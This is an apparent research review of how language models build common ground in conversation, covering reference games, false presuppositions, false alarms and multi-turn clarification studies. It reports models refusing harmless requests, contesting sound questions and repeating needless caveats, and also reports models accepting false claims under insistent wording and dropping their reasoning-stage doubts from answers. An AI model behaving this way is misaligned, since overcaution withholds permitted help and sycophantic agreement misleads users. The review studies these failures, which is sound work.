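Psychologists can watch common ground grow in a repeated reference game, where one player describes a picture so that the other can pick it out from a set. The same pictures come up again in later rounds, and people shorten their descriptions as they go. Similarly, a patient may begin by asking a nurse for the medicine for her back pain in the small blue bottle, and a week later just ask for her "back meds".

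Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, had five models play six rounds with sets of four similar pictures. As speakers, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3 Opus used more words in later rounds, while IDEFICS and LLaVA mostly repeated their first descriptions. Telling the models to follow Grice's maxim of quantity made GPT-4 and Claude briefer, but they kept switching to new words, so their partner had to interpret each new description from scratch. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude behaved roughly like people only when told to shorten their descriptions and reuse their earlier words.

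The models did much better as listeners. When they saw the pictures once at the start, with fixed labels, GPT-4 and Claude chose correctly every time by the end. Without the record of earlier rounds, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 83.8% as the human descriptions got shorter, so the record helped. GPT-4 may have used it to match words to labels without looking closely at the pictures. When the pictures were reshuffled each time, GPT-4 barely improved from round to round.

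Still, this is some of the best evidence that a model can keep track of what a conversation has settled without speaking accordingly. GPT-4 could use earlier descriptions to interpret a short one, but it kept producing long ones. If the same is true of caveats, a model that repeats the allergy warning may be able to use the fact that nobody has an allergy.

The more recent *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) found that pairs of AI models kept confirming things excessively even in the later rounds of a game. They started at 90% accuracy and got worse, their speakers remained wordy, and the number of turns didn't fall. Human pairs started at 80% and passed 90% by the fourth round, using fewer words and turns. They sometimes referred openly to what they shared, as in "the one we worked hard on last time". The models' repeated confirmation is closer to the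 walnut warning than a missing follow-up question is, although asking a partner to confirm a picture is not the same as warning a user about a risk.

*TRACE* (2026) describes a similar comparison by Zhao and Conwell, whose models included GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, but the AI pairs developed no comparable shorthand.

### Training models to shorten

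Models can learn some of this from preference training. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, searched the scripts of 2,000 television episodes for places where a character mentions something at length and later refers to it more briefly. They turned these into about 21,000 ranked pairs, with the short version ranked higher if the thing had already come up and the long version ranked higher if it was new. A model can't satisfy both kinds of pair by always being brief, so it has to consider what came before. The researchers also taught the models to write a special marker before referring to something again.

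In a word game where the speaker has to describe household objects without naming them, the trained version of Gemma, a small Google model, shortened its descriptions by 26% over six rounds, from 42 characters to 31. The trained version of Llama shortened its descriptions by 14%, while those from untrained models often grew longer. Listeners became more accurate as the trained models' descriptions got shorter. The training did little or no damage to general ability, as Gemma's score on a broad test rose 0.2 points and Llama's fell 0.8.

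People shortened their descriptions to about 17 characters. That figure somewhat overstates how well people did, because the researchers excluded the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their descriptions, apparently thinking the instructions required it.

The training also carried over to answers based on official documents about subjects such as social security and driving. Of 481 cases, trained Gemma's wording was more concise in 121 and the original model's in 45, and most of the rest were ties.

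Hua and colleagues trained models on ways of referring to things, but their design would also suit warnings well. One training pair would favour an answer with the allergy warning when nobody has mentioned allergies, and another would favour the same answer without it when the guests have been checked for allergies. They also point out that a model trained this way learns a pattern in the data, with no incentive to save anyone effort. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) addresses this by simulating whole games between a speaker model and a listener model and rewarding both success and low effort.

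### How rarely benchmarks score grounding

Developers tend to improve what benchmarks measure, and few benchmarks measure how models build shared understanding. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), two trained coders rated 16 benchmarks on eight properties of interaction. Only RIFTS and Common Ground got full marks for grounding, which required explicitly scoring how a model establishes, maintains or repairs common ground. Common Ground is based on a puzzle that a person and an AI solve together.

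RIFTS got no marks for keeping track of context over several turns, since it scores a single reply. Common Ground is therefore the only one of the 16 benchmarks with full marks for both context tracking and grounding. Four others, including the popular Chatbot Arena, got partial credit for grounding because their later turns depend on earlier ones. The researchers picked benchmarks for their influence and relevance, so two in 16 is not an estimate for the whole field.

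Newer benchmarks include longer conversations. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) begin each conversation with a vague request and continue with two more that depend on what came before. The best of nine models completed 69.6% of single requests but only 39.8% of whole conversations. A model that succeeded independently 69.6% of the time would get all three requests right only about 34% of the time, so the drop alone isn't evidence of forgetting. Stronger evidence of a problem is that all nine models scored lower on the later requests than on the first. Real assistants may also have to work from a summary of earlier sessions, but according to *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), most grounding research has studied short conversations in which the whole history is available.

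Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran a small experiment directly relevant to caveats. They gave medical, legal and technical questions to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout under four sets of instructions. Most questions left out important details, but some included everything the model needed. Coders scored each reply from 0 to 2 on clarification and on "verification support", which includes stating assumptions and uncertainties that the user may want to check.

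When the user had supplied the details, Claude asked for less clarification, and its average on that measure fell from 0.58 to 0.25. Its average for verification support, which includes stating assumptions and uncertainties, hardly changed, from 0.79 to 0.75. Llama's verification support was also steady, a pattern the researchers call "always-on". This finding rests on only 12 fully specified transcripts per model, and the details came in the question itself, not in an earlier turn that the model had accepted. One of the four sets of instructions also required verification support, and a note on how to check a medical answer can be useful even to someone who has given every detail.

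## How models treat what a question takes for granted

A user who thinks a point is settled will often take it for granted in the next question. Experiments on presuppositions test how models handle these assumptions, especially whether they correct false ones. Nearly all of these experiments use single questions, so they show how readily a model accepts an assumption but give only indirect evidence of whether it keeps track of what a conversation has settled.

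### Triggers and projection

Suppose the dinner host asks a friend who is helping in the kitchen, "Does Ben know that the walnuts have burnt again?" By using "know", she takes for granted, or presupposes, that the walnuts have burnt, and by using "again", she presupposes that this has happened before. Linguists call such words presupposition triggers. "Know" is a factive verb, like "realise", "resent" and "find out", which means that speakers normally use it only with something they take to be true. If the host had asked whether Ben *thinks* the walnuts have burnt, she would not have presupposed that they had.

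Presuppositions also survive when a sentence is negated or made conditional. "Ben doesn't know that the walnuts have burnt again" still implies that the walnuts have burnt, and so does "If Ben knows that the walnuts have burnt again, he'll order pizza." Linguists call this projection. It means a plain yes or no can't correct a false presupposition, because whichever the friend says, she has implicitly accepted that the walnuts are burnt.

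She can accommodate the presupposition by saying, "Not yet, I'll tell him," reject it by saying, "They haven't burnt, they're meant to be that dark," or question it by asking, "Again? I thought this was your first batch." The right choice depends on what she has seen and what the host has told her. If she has no reason to doubt the host, she would normally accommodate the presupposition, and asking would be a little odd.

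### Loaded questions about German parties

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested whether a model that knows a fact also corrects a question that presupposes the opposite. They used a German voting advice tool for the 2024 European elections, in which the parties had stated their positions on 38 claims. From this they wrote 882 loaded questions about four parties, each using a factive verb to presuppose something false. One question was whether voters resented the fact that the AfD, a far-right party, opposes permanent border controls between EU countries, when the party actually supports them.

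They also asked directly whether each party held each position, wording the question once so that the right answer was yes and once so that it was no. Each model answered every question three times.

| Model | Accepted the falsehood (%) | Imprecise answer (%) | Rejected it (%) | Direct questions right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 20.7 | 51.4 |
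| Mistral 7B | 64.1 | 25.5 | 10.4 | 61.6 |

Llama's accuracy on the direct questions was about chance, so ignorance may explain much of its failure. Ignorance can't explain all of GPT-4o's failure, because even on the facts where it got all six direct answers right, it rejected the false presupposition three times out of three for only 53% of the loaded questions. On the facts where Mistral got all six right, its most common result was to accept the falsehood all three times. The models do seem to have learned these facts, since a model that said yes to everything would get only three of the six direct answers right.

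Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the models have picked up a human habit of avoiding open disagreement, which can embarrass the other person. In line with this, GPT-4o correctly answered 89.5% of the direct questions whose answer was yes and 63.6% of those whose answer was no.

GPT-4o was more likely to reject falsehoods about the AfD than about the other parties, even where its direct answers suggested that it barely knew the AfD's position. This could reflect sensible caution or a tendency to dispute any claim about the party. Loaded questions with true presuppositions would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not analyse the answers they collected to such questions. In a companion study, they varied the presupposition trigger and the sentence around it, and the models again struggled to reject false presuppositions.

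### How much reasoning helps

These three models answer immediately, but many newer ones write out a chain of reasoning first. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) compared six models with reasoning on and with it off or minimal. They gave the models about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, each in five increasingly insistent wordings. For example, the mildest wording is a request to verify whether the Great Sphinx is east of the Nile (it is west), and the strongest is a demand for a report confirming that it is east.

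This study includes both true and false claims. A model is right if it agrees with a true claim or disagrees with a false one. The figures below are averages over the five wordings, with the result without reasoning (or with minimal reasoning) listed first.

| Model | Right about true claims (%) | Right about false claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64.2 / 75.1 | 45.1 / 58.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 76.8 / 69.8 | 54.7 / 67.2 |
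| Qwen 3 32B | 80.0 / 77.3 | 59.7 / 66.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 74.3 / 74.1 | 63.3 / 68.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.4 / 82.8 | 71.6 / 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.2 / 86.2 | 68.6 / 73.7 |

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still left 26% to 42% of the false claims unchallenged. When the wording was most insistent, they left 37% to 70% unchallenged.

The smaller Qwen model gained 12.5 points on false claims but lost 7 on true ones, so part of its improvement came from agreeing less in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS improved on both, so reasoning can help with false claims without making a model reject more true ones.

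Insistence had the opposite effect. As the wording got stronger, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning agreed more with both true and false claims, so its accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on true claims and fell from 84% to 59% on false ones. The task may explain some of this change, since the strongest wordings ask for an article or report instead of an answer. The study also uses "presupposition" loosely. Someone who writes "It is widely accepted that the Sphinx sits east of the Nile" is asserting the claim, which makes it easier to dispute than a claim that a question takes for granted.

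Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which a reasoning model had supported a false claim. The model had expressed doubt while reasoning in 57% of them. Much of that doubt was evidently missing from the answers shown to the user, because those answers tended to be confident and reasoning models gave fewer neutral answers overall. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

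### Missed falsehoods and false alarms

A model can miss a false presupposition, or it can raise a false alarm by contesting a true one. A false alarm is more like the walnut warning, because in both cases the model treats as doubtful something the user could reasonably take for granted.

Correcting a harmless inaccuracy is also a kind of false alarm. A cook who asks which other vegetables go well with tomatoes isn't helped by hearing that tomatoes are botanically fruit. A similar false alarm can occur when a user reports a belief. Suppose the host says her uncle believes that toasting makes walnuts safe for people with allergies, and asks how to correct him. She has said nothing false, but according to PsyPost's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, models often fail to acknowledge that a person can hold a false belief.

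When a model misses a false assumption, the harm may grow as the conversation goes on, because later questions can build on it. *What Patients Really Ask* (Xiong, Jia and Wong, 2026) found that whether a question contained a wrong assumption depended heavily on how wrong the earlier questions leading to it had been. This correlation doesn't show that answers that left false assumptions uncorrected caused the later ones, but it is a good reason to want models to correct them.

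Most research has focused on models' failure to notice false presuppositions, often using test sets in which every question contains one. A model that contested every question would get a perfect score on such a test.

*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started with 994 common myths about cancer and had models write patient questions that take a myth for granted. In one, a woman with advanced lymphoma has heard from companions that she won't be treated, and her child asks what to expect. The disease is in fact treatable at that stage and sometimes curable. The researchers kept questions that a model had failed to correct, and physicians confirmed a false presupposition in 585 of them. None of the 17 models tested fully corrected the false presupposition in more than 43% of these questions. Because the questions were chosen for being difficult, that figure is weak evidence of how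 often models miss falsehoods in ordinary ones.

Some of the questions also blur the difference between a false presupposition and a missing caveat. In one, the family of a man with melanoma plans regular skin checks of his whole body and asks how often he should have them. To pass, a model has to add that melanoma can also develop in places a skin check doesn't usually cover, such as the eyes. The family never said otherwise, so the model is arguably adding a caveat rather than correcting a false presupposition.

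The physicians found no false presupposition in 150 of the 888 questions they reviewed, and these became the controls. They are hard controls because the models that wrote and screened them had treated them as containing misconceptions. Zhu and colleagues then tuned a prompt with an instruction to watch for false presuppositions. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 80% of the false presuppositions, but it also found fault with 41% of the 150 sound questions.

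### How often models contest sound questions

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) provides the best evidence on false alarms. It tested five models on four sets of questions, each with sound questions as controls. The sets were Cancer-Myth, CREPE, (QA)² and Syn-QA². CREPE comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and (QA)² consists of search queries. Syn-QA² pairs questions built on true facts from a database with altered versions, such as one about the year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe.

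Gemini 3 Flash graded every answer, including its own, from 1 to 5. On the three sets that need no medical training, the researchers compared its grades with those of three people and found the model's grades at least as reliable. In the table, a false alarm is a grade of 1 or 2 on a sound question, meaning the answer called the question mistaken or was mainly needless scepticism. The models had no special instructions or reference documents.

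| Question set | Falsehoods Gemini 3 Flash ignored or reinforced (%) | Its false alarms (%) | False alarms by four smaller models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| CREPE | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| (QA)² | 15 | 2 | 10–19 |
| Syn-QA² | 24 | 8 | 21–57 |

Models that are simply asked a question rarely dispute its assumptions when they are true, except when the question concerns obscure facts. Wang and colleagues attribute false alarms to weak fact-checking, in which a model rejects whatever it can't confirm.

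This could matter a great deal in conversation, because users often settle things that a model can't look up, such as whether the host's six guests have allergies. Many Cancer-Myth questions contain personal details that no model could check, yet none of the five models contested a sound question, which is reassuring.

Models behave differently when they have to check presuppositions separately. When asked whether statements taken from the sound Cancer-Myth questions were true, Gemini 3 Flash accepted only 33% of them, and 22% with reasoning switched on. It correctly rejected at least 93% of the false statements with or without reasoning.

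Part of the problem may be that these statements lose their context. In one question, a man writes that his pregnant wife has breast cancer, that her oncologist strongly recommended ending the pregnancy, and that they are now looking for a surrogate. For the fact-check, this became the general claim that doctors recommend ending a pregnancy to treat breast cancer. A model could reasonably doubt that claim, even though the oncologist's advice to this couple is not in question.

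Models are also poor at telling sound questions from those with false presuppositions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports a test with 500 of each kind from CREPE. When asked directly whether a question was sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound ones an average score of 0.93 and the others 0.84. Because these scores are so close, a stricter model will also block many sound questions. On four of five models, a filter cut the share of false-presupposition questions that were answered to 7–9%, but it let through at most a quarter of the sound ones.

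### Whether teaching models to object causes false alarms

Wang and colleagues also tuned prompts automatically by repeatedly rewriting the instructions to improve the grades, once using only false-presupposition questions and once including sound questions too. The table gives the percentage of false presuppositions that Gemini 3 Flash clearly corrected, then the percentage of sound questions on which it raised a false alarm.

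| Question set | No tuning | Tuned on false presuppositions only | Tuned on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | 29 / 0 | 97 / 75 | 50 / 3 |
| CREPE | 71 / 0 | 83 / 14 | 82 / 11 |
| Syn-QA² | 76 / 8 | 95 / 35 | 94 / 28 |

Including sound questions prevented nearly all the false alarms on Cancer-Myth but also eliminated most of the improvement in corrections. It made little difference on the other two sets. Even on cancer questions, it does not reliably prevent false alarms. According to the *Cancer-Myth* project page, the prompt that raised false alarms on 41% of sound questions came from tuning that also used some of the sound questions.

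Whether such a prompt is worth using depends on how common false presuppositions are. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real questions from WildChat and found false presuppositions in about 13. If m is the share of false presuppositions that a model fails to correct clearly and a is its false-alarm rate, the share of all answers that go wrong is 0.13m + 0.87a. With the Cancer-Myth figures, that share is about 9% without tuning, 66% with the prompt tuned only on false presuppositions, and 9% with the prompt tuned on both.

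The sum counts a missed falsehood and a false alarm equally, which is hard to defend when a missed falsehood may lead a patient to give up on treatment. But a missed falsehood would have to be more than seven times as bad as a false alarm for the prompt tuned only on false presuppositions to score better. It surely is for some cancer questions. Patients may also hold false beliefs more often than WildChat users do, which would make that prompt look better.

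A milder instruction had a side effect even closer to the repeated caveat. It told models to look for errors in the question before answering, point out any they found, and otherwise answer normally. On the grading scale, a 4 for a sound question means the model answered properly but may have added a minor needless qualification or a comment about checking. On CREPE, the share of such answers rose from 1% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0% to 30% for Llama 3 8B, and from 0% to 14% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these additions may only be remarks that the question contains no errors. Three of the five models, including Qwen and Gemini, also corrected fewer false presuppositions with the instruction than without it.

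The evidence so far concerns instructions, and there is less on training. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on false-presupposition questions from Cancer-Myth together with sound questions from a general science test. Its clear corrections rose from 1% to 89%, but it also contested every sound cancer question. Every cancer question in the training data had contained a falsehood, so the model probably learned to object to any question about cancer. When they trained the same model on CREPE, where both kinds of question come from the same forum, the rate at which it objected to sound questions rose only from 2% to 5%, but corrections fell from 24% to 19%.

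Training a model to catch false assumptions can therefore make it contest true ones, at least when the model is small and the data unbalanced. It is still a hypothesis that preference training does the same to commercial chatbots. This would be plausible if raters rewarded corrections of medical myths but seldom saw medical questions whose assumptions were true. A developer could test the hypothesis by giving a model the same set of questions with true assumptions before and after preference training and comparing how many it contests.

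## Whether answers change after the user clarifies

Once the dinner host says that none of her guests has an allergy, the assistant has a reason to answer differently from then on. Several experiments test whether models respond to information like this in longer conversations. The largest experiment on clarification covers a riskier misunderstanding, in which a request looks harmful but has an innocent purpose.

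### Requests that look harmful

*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CarryOnBench, a benchmark built from 398 such requests. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media. A model might reasonably refuse, but the user is taking a marketing course and wants to know how people copy a celebrity's style.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, plays the user. A script decides what kind of message it sends next, and the model chooses the words. The messages fall into three groups:

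- A clarification adds information. The user gives the innocent purpose without asking again, asks again with the purpose included, or moves to a related question.
- A challenge adds none. The user complains about the refusal or puts the same request in other words.
- A filler, such as "Hmm" or "I see", only keeps the conversation going.

Two thirds of the scripts contain at least one clarification. The model answers two to six times in each conversation. The researchers ran all 5,970 conversations with each of 14 models.

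The researchers measured helpfulness with checklists. Five models answered each request knowing its innocent purpose, and another model broke their answers into separate points. A model then removed points that could help someone do harm. The remaining points became yes/no questions, an average of 18 per request. A typical question is whether the answer explains the consent rules in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

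Each answer's score is the fraction of checklist points it covers. The whole conversation's score is the fraction covered by at least one answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the answers. It agreed with one researcher on 72% of the points they checked and with another on 79%, and the two researchers agreed with each other on 78%.

Zheng and colleagues compared four conditions: the model's first answer, its answer to a single message that includes the purpose, a conversation with clarification, and one without. Here are the percentages of the checklist that six of the models covered.

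| Model | First answer | Purpose stated at the start | Conversation with clarification | Conversation without clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 10.5 | 25.2 | 52.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 45.9 | 49.9 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 29.6 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 30.6 | 70.7 | 75.2 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37.6 | 72.1 | 74.8 | 48.6 |

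Across all 14 models, first answers covered 10.5% to 37.6% of the checklist, and conversations with clarification covered 37.0% to 75.2%. Without clarification, coverage rose only 4.6 to 19.9 points above the first answer. The models could evidently provide much more than their first answers included, and clarification led them to provide more of it.

For every model except DeepSeek V3.1, the answers in a conversation with clarification together covered more of the checklist than a single answer to a message that stated the purpose. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a conversation can work better than explaining everything at the start, but comparing several answers with one is unfair. Each answer after the first reply in a conversation with clarification covered 31% to 33% of the checklist on average, while a single answer to a message that stated the purpose averaged 53% across the 14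 models. A user who explains her purpose late may still get the information, but she has to collect it from several messages.

### Reasons and pressure

The scripts also allow a comparison of the answers that follow each kind of message. These figures show how much more or less of the checklist an answer covered than the same model's average answer.

| What the user has just done | Difference (percentage points) |
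|---|---|
| Given the purpose without asking again | +16.4 |
| Asked again with the purpose included | +14.9 |
| Moved to a related question | +8.6 |
| Challenged the refusal | −7.1 |
| Paused ("Hmm") | −14.9 |
| Acknowledged the answer ("I see") | −16.1 |

The first row, where the user only gives her purpose, is the best evidence that models use what a conversation has established, because the model has to connect that purpose to a request from an earlier message. When the user asks again, her latest message contains a complete and harmless question, so a model could do well by reading only that message.

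Challenges add no information, so a model that responds to information should not become more forthcoming after one. The figure of −7.1 fits this, since it means that answers to challenges covered less than average. But that average includes all the answers that followed a clarification, so the figure doesn't mean that a challenge made an answer worse than the one before.

Zheng and colleagues also say that models treat a user who pauses as more suspicious than one who pushes back. A simpler explanation is that a user who writes "Hmm" or "I see" isn't asking for anything, so a short reply is appropriate, and a short reply covers few points.

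The models held firm here, whereas in the maths experiment by Lachenmaier and colleagues, some models abandoned correct answers when asked only "Are you sure?" Perhaps safety training makes models less likely to change a refusal than a maths answer. The important question in both experiments is whether a model changes its answer for a good reason, and a model can do well at this on one subject and badly on another.

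CarryOnBench covers only part of the test described earlier, which checks whether a model can report a settled point, use it and retain it. The results show models using clarifications, but they are weaker evidence about retention because the clarifications come at different places in the scripts and many conversations contain more than one. To measure retention, researchers could have the user state her purpose once and then compare the model's answers one, three and five messages later.

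### The cost in safety

The models also became less safe as they became more helpful. GPT-5.2 rated the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and answers that scored 4 or more counted as harmful. With clarification, the share of conversations containing any harmful answer was 4.3 to 55.6 percentage points higher than the share of first answers that were harmful.

| Model | First answers over the threshold (%) | Conversations with clarification over the threshold (%) |
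|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.3 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 7.8 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 24.9 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 9.4 | 65.0 |

GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3-Next were almost equally helpful by the end, but Qwen3-Next crossed the threshold more than twice as often. So a model can use a clarification well without losing as much safety as Qwen3-Next did.

Part of the increase comes from counting the worst of several answers. If each answer crosses the threshold with probability v, independently of the others, at least one of n answers does so with probability 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ. For Qwen3-Next, v is 0.094, so four answers would raise the rate from 9.4% to about 33% even if the answers became no more harmful. The observed rate was 65%, so they probably did become more harmful. The average harm score of a single answer also rose, from 1.72 at the start to 2.56 with clarification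 and 2.01 without.

The scale could make a model look less safe for dropping a warning that the user had made unnecessary. An answer that gives a warning or general, neutral information scores 2, while one that engages with the request without the necessary precautions or disclaimers scores 3. Dropping the warning wouldn't push the score over the threshold, since a 4 requires content that the rules prohibit. The judge's instructions also include the request and the response but not the user's innocent purpose, so some answers that suited that purpose may have received high scores.

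The user's innocent purpose is always real in this benchmark, but elsewhere a model has only the user's word for it. The model can accept that purpose for the conversation and still decline to give information that would be dangerous if the user's statement were false.

### Repeated information and repeated caveats

Zheng and colleagues noticed that some models seemed to become more helpful while largely repeating themselves, which they call redundant recovery. They measured redundancy as the share of an answer's checklist points that earlier answers had already covered:

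Rₜ = |Sₜ ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₜ₋₁)| / |Sₜ|

With clarification, redundancy rose from 36.2% at turn 4 to 77.4% at turn 12. Turns include the user's messages, so these are the model's second and sixth answers. Redundancy rises almost automatically as a conversation covers more of the checklist, so the increase doesn't by itself show a greater tendency to repeat. If a model has covered 12 of 18 points and picks the points for its next answer at random, two thirds of them will be repeats on average, even if its habits haven't changed since the first answer.

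It is fairer to compare each redundancy figure with the share of the checklist that earlier answers had covered, because a model choosing at random would score that share. For the second answer, this share is the average coverage of first answers across the 14 models. For the sixth answer, it is an upper limit.

| Conversations | Answer | Redundancy (%) | Checklist already covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
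| With clarification | Second | 36.2 | about 24 |
| With clarification | Sixth | 77.4 | at most 66 |
| Without clarification | Second | 44.2 | about 24 |
| Without clarification | Sixth | 59.2 | at most 39 |

When the user clarifies, redundancy exceeds the rate expected from random choice by about 12 percentage points in the second answer and at least 11 in the sixth. Without clarification, it exceeds that rate by about 20 percentage points in the second answer and at least 20 in the sixth. So much of the increase over a conversation probably comes from fewer unused points being left on the checklist, while the models repeat themselves more throughout when the user tells them nothing new. Random choice is only a rough standard, because some points are more obvious than others and any careful writer would return to the obvious ones.

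The same effect makes models hard to compare. GPT-5 Mini had the highest redundancy, but its first answers had also covered more than any other model's, so it had less to add. GPT-OSS had the lowest redundancy and the least informative first answers.

The checklist consists of useful information, not caveats, so if a model ended all six answers with a warning against impersonating people, redundancy would rise only if the warning matched a point on the list. Redundancy would also rise when a user asked for more detail on a point and the model rightly returned to it. Someone could use the same conversations for a better measurement by marking every warning that addresses the harmful reading of the request, then checking whether those warnings become rarer once the user has given her purpose and the model has accepted it.

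### Details that arrive one at a time

A user can also clarify an ordinary request by supplying details she left out. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as coding, maths and summarising, and split each into small pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes, so he needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that has already answered three hours has to correct itself.

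Fifteen models did 39% worse on average when the details arrived gradually. They kept 95% of their original performance when they received the same split instructions as a single list, so the splitting itself didn't cause most of the drop.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less able or less consistent. They measured best-case performance as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Best-case performance fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still solve the problem, but whether they did depended largely on how the conversation went. They tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own mistaken answers.

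Repeating the details helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received the details as a list and 59.1% when it received them one at a time. When the user then restated them all in a final message, it scored 76.6%. That message contained everything it needed, so the earlier conversation must have lowered its score.

Those models are from 2025 or earlier. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), a follow-up, tested newer models on conversations in which users also changed details and switched tasks. For example, a user might ask for a restaurant in New York, then later say she wants one in Brooklyn. In this report's terms, she has reopened a settled point, and the model has to replace the old location instead of keeping both.

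After six such changes, GPT 5.5's accuracy on school maths problems was 80.5%, compared with 99.0% when it got the whole problem at once. Results on the other tasks varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 75% to 72% on database queries, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76% on software tasks but fell from 36% to 15% on web-style searches. Three other models scored zero on the software tasks, but at least some of those failures came from agents running out of tool calls, which is weak evidence of whether they understood the user.

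Losing track in this way doesn't seem inevitable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents and found that at least one kept nearly all of its single-message performance. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models get lost because they misinterpret what users want, not because they lack ability. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), Chen, Wu and Leskovec brought small models back to 92–100% of their single-message performance by training them on their own answers to complete instructions.

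ToolTurns, the benchmark of linked requests described earlier, shows a milder decline. Its best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 74.7% of opening requests, 65.4% of second requests and 68.6% of third requests. Gholami and colleagues point out that their judge saw only the evidence an agent gathered for the current request. If an agent looked up a team's schedule for the first request and reused it for the third, the judge might have marked the schedule as made up. The scoring may therefore have penalised agents for relying on what the conversation had already established, so the lower scores on later requests are weaker evidence of forgetting than they appear.

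All these studies measure whether a model gets the task right, but a correct answer can still include a redundant warning. The studies do suggest a possible cause of such warnings. If models rely too heavily on their own earlier answers, they may also copy the caveats in them.

### Removing the model's earlier answers

Researchers can test this reliance by changing the conversation history. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.2, continue 350 real conversations from different versions of the history. One version was complete, another replaced each earlier answer with a one-sentence summary, and a third kept the user's messages but replaced each answer with a placeholder.

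GPT-5 often judged the answers based on summaries to be as good as those based on the full history, or better, and the median summary-based answer was about 25% shorter. The placeholders lowered quality somewhat. The models could answer with so little context partly because 36% of the users' later messages were new requests that made sense on their own.

In one conversation, which resembles the walnut case, a user was learning about RMSProp, a method that adjusts the size of the steps a neural network takes during training. She asked why dividing by a certain quantity helps, got an answer, and then asked whether the division would slow the network down when it is far from the right solution. Given the full history, the model wrote about 11,000 characters listing eight benefits of the division. Most of the list answered her previous question again, and only two points addressed the new one.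 Given summaries instead, it wrote about 3,800 characters, and three of its four points addressed the new question.

Huang and colleagues then looked for cases where something from an earlier answer had spoiled a later one. An annotator model found them in 104 of 729 answers by GPT-5.2, or 14.3%. In the most common type, GPT-5.2 continued with an earlier storyline, assumption or task after the user had asked for something else. When the researchers replaced the earlier answers in 96 of the flagged cases with unrelated text of the same length, the annotator found no problem in any of them.

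The perfect result is good evidence that length alone didn't cause the errors, but it is less impressive than it sounds. Random encyclopedia passages contain no earlier storyline to continue, so that kind of error could hardly occur. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again from the original history.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tried a similar change on conversations like those of Laban and colleagues, using five models that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replaced every earlier answer with the word "Acknowledged", which raised the final score by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 over 2,973 conversations. In a smaller sample, using the word once raised the score by 0.069, and repeating it to match the original answer's length raised it by 0.068. This again suggests that length is not the main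 problem.

The researchers also replaced the model's earlier answers, one at a time, in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result, though most replacements made no difference. Because trying several replacements gives a conversation several chances to improve by luck, they replayed some of the conversations unchanged for comparison. The replacements helped more than the replays did. So a model's earlier answers usually do little harm, but a particular one sometimes does.

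An early allergy warning to the dinner host might therefore make later ones more likely, though neither study tested this. An experimenter could write two versions of the assistant's first reply, one with a warning and one without, have the host settle the allergy question in both conversations, and count the later warnings in each.

However, deleting earlier answers wouldn't be a safe fix. If placeholders replace them, the history keeps the host's statement about her guests but loses the assistant's reply that nuts are fine, so the model could no longer see that it had accepted what she said. A summary might preserve the acceptance if its writer thought that worth keeping.

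### When models change too much

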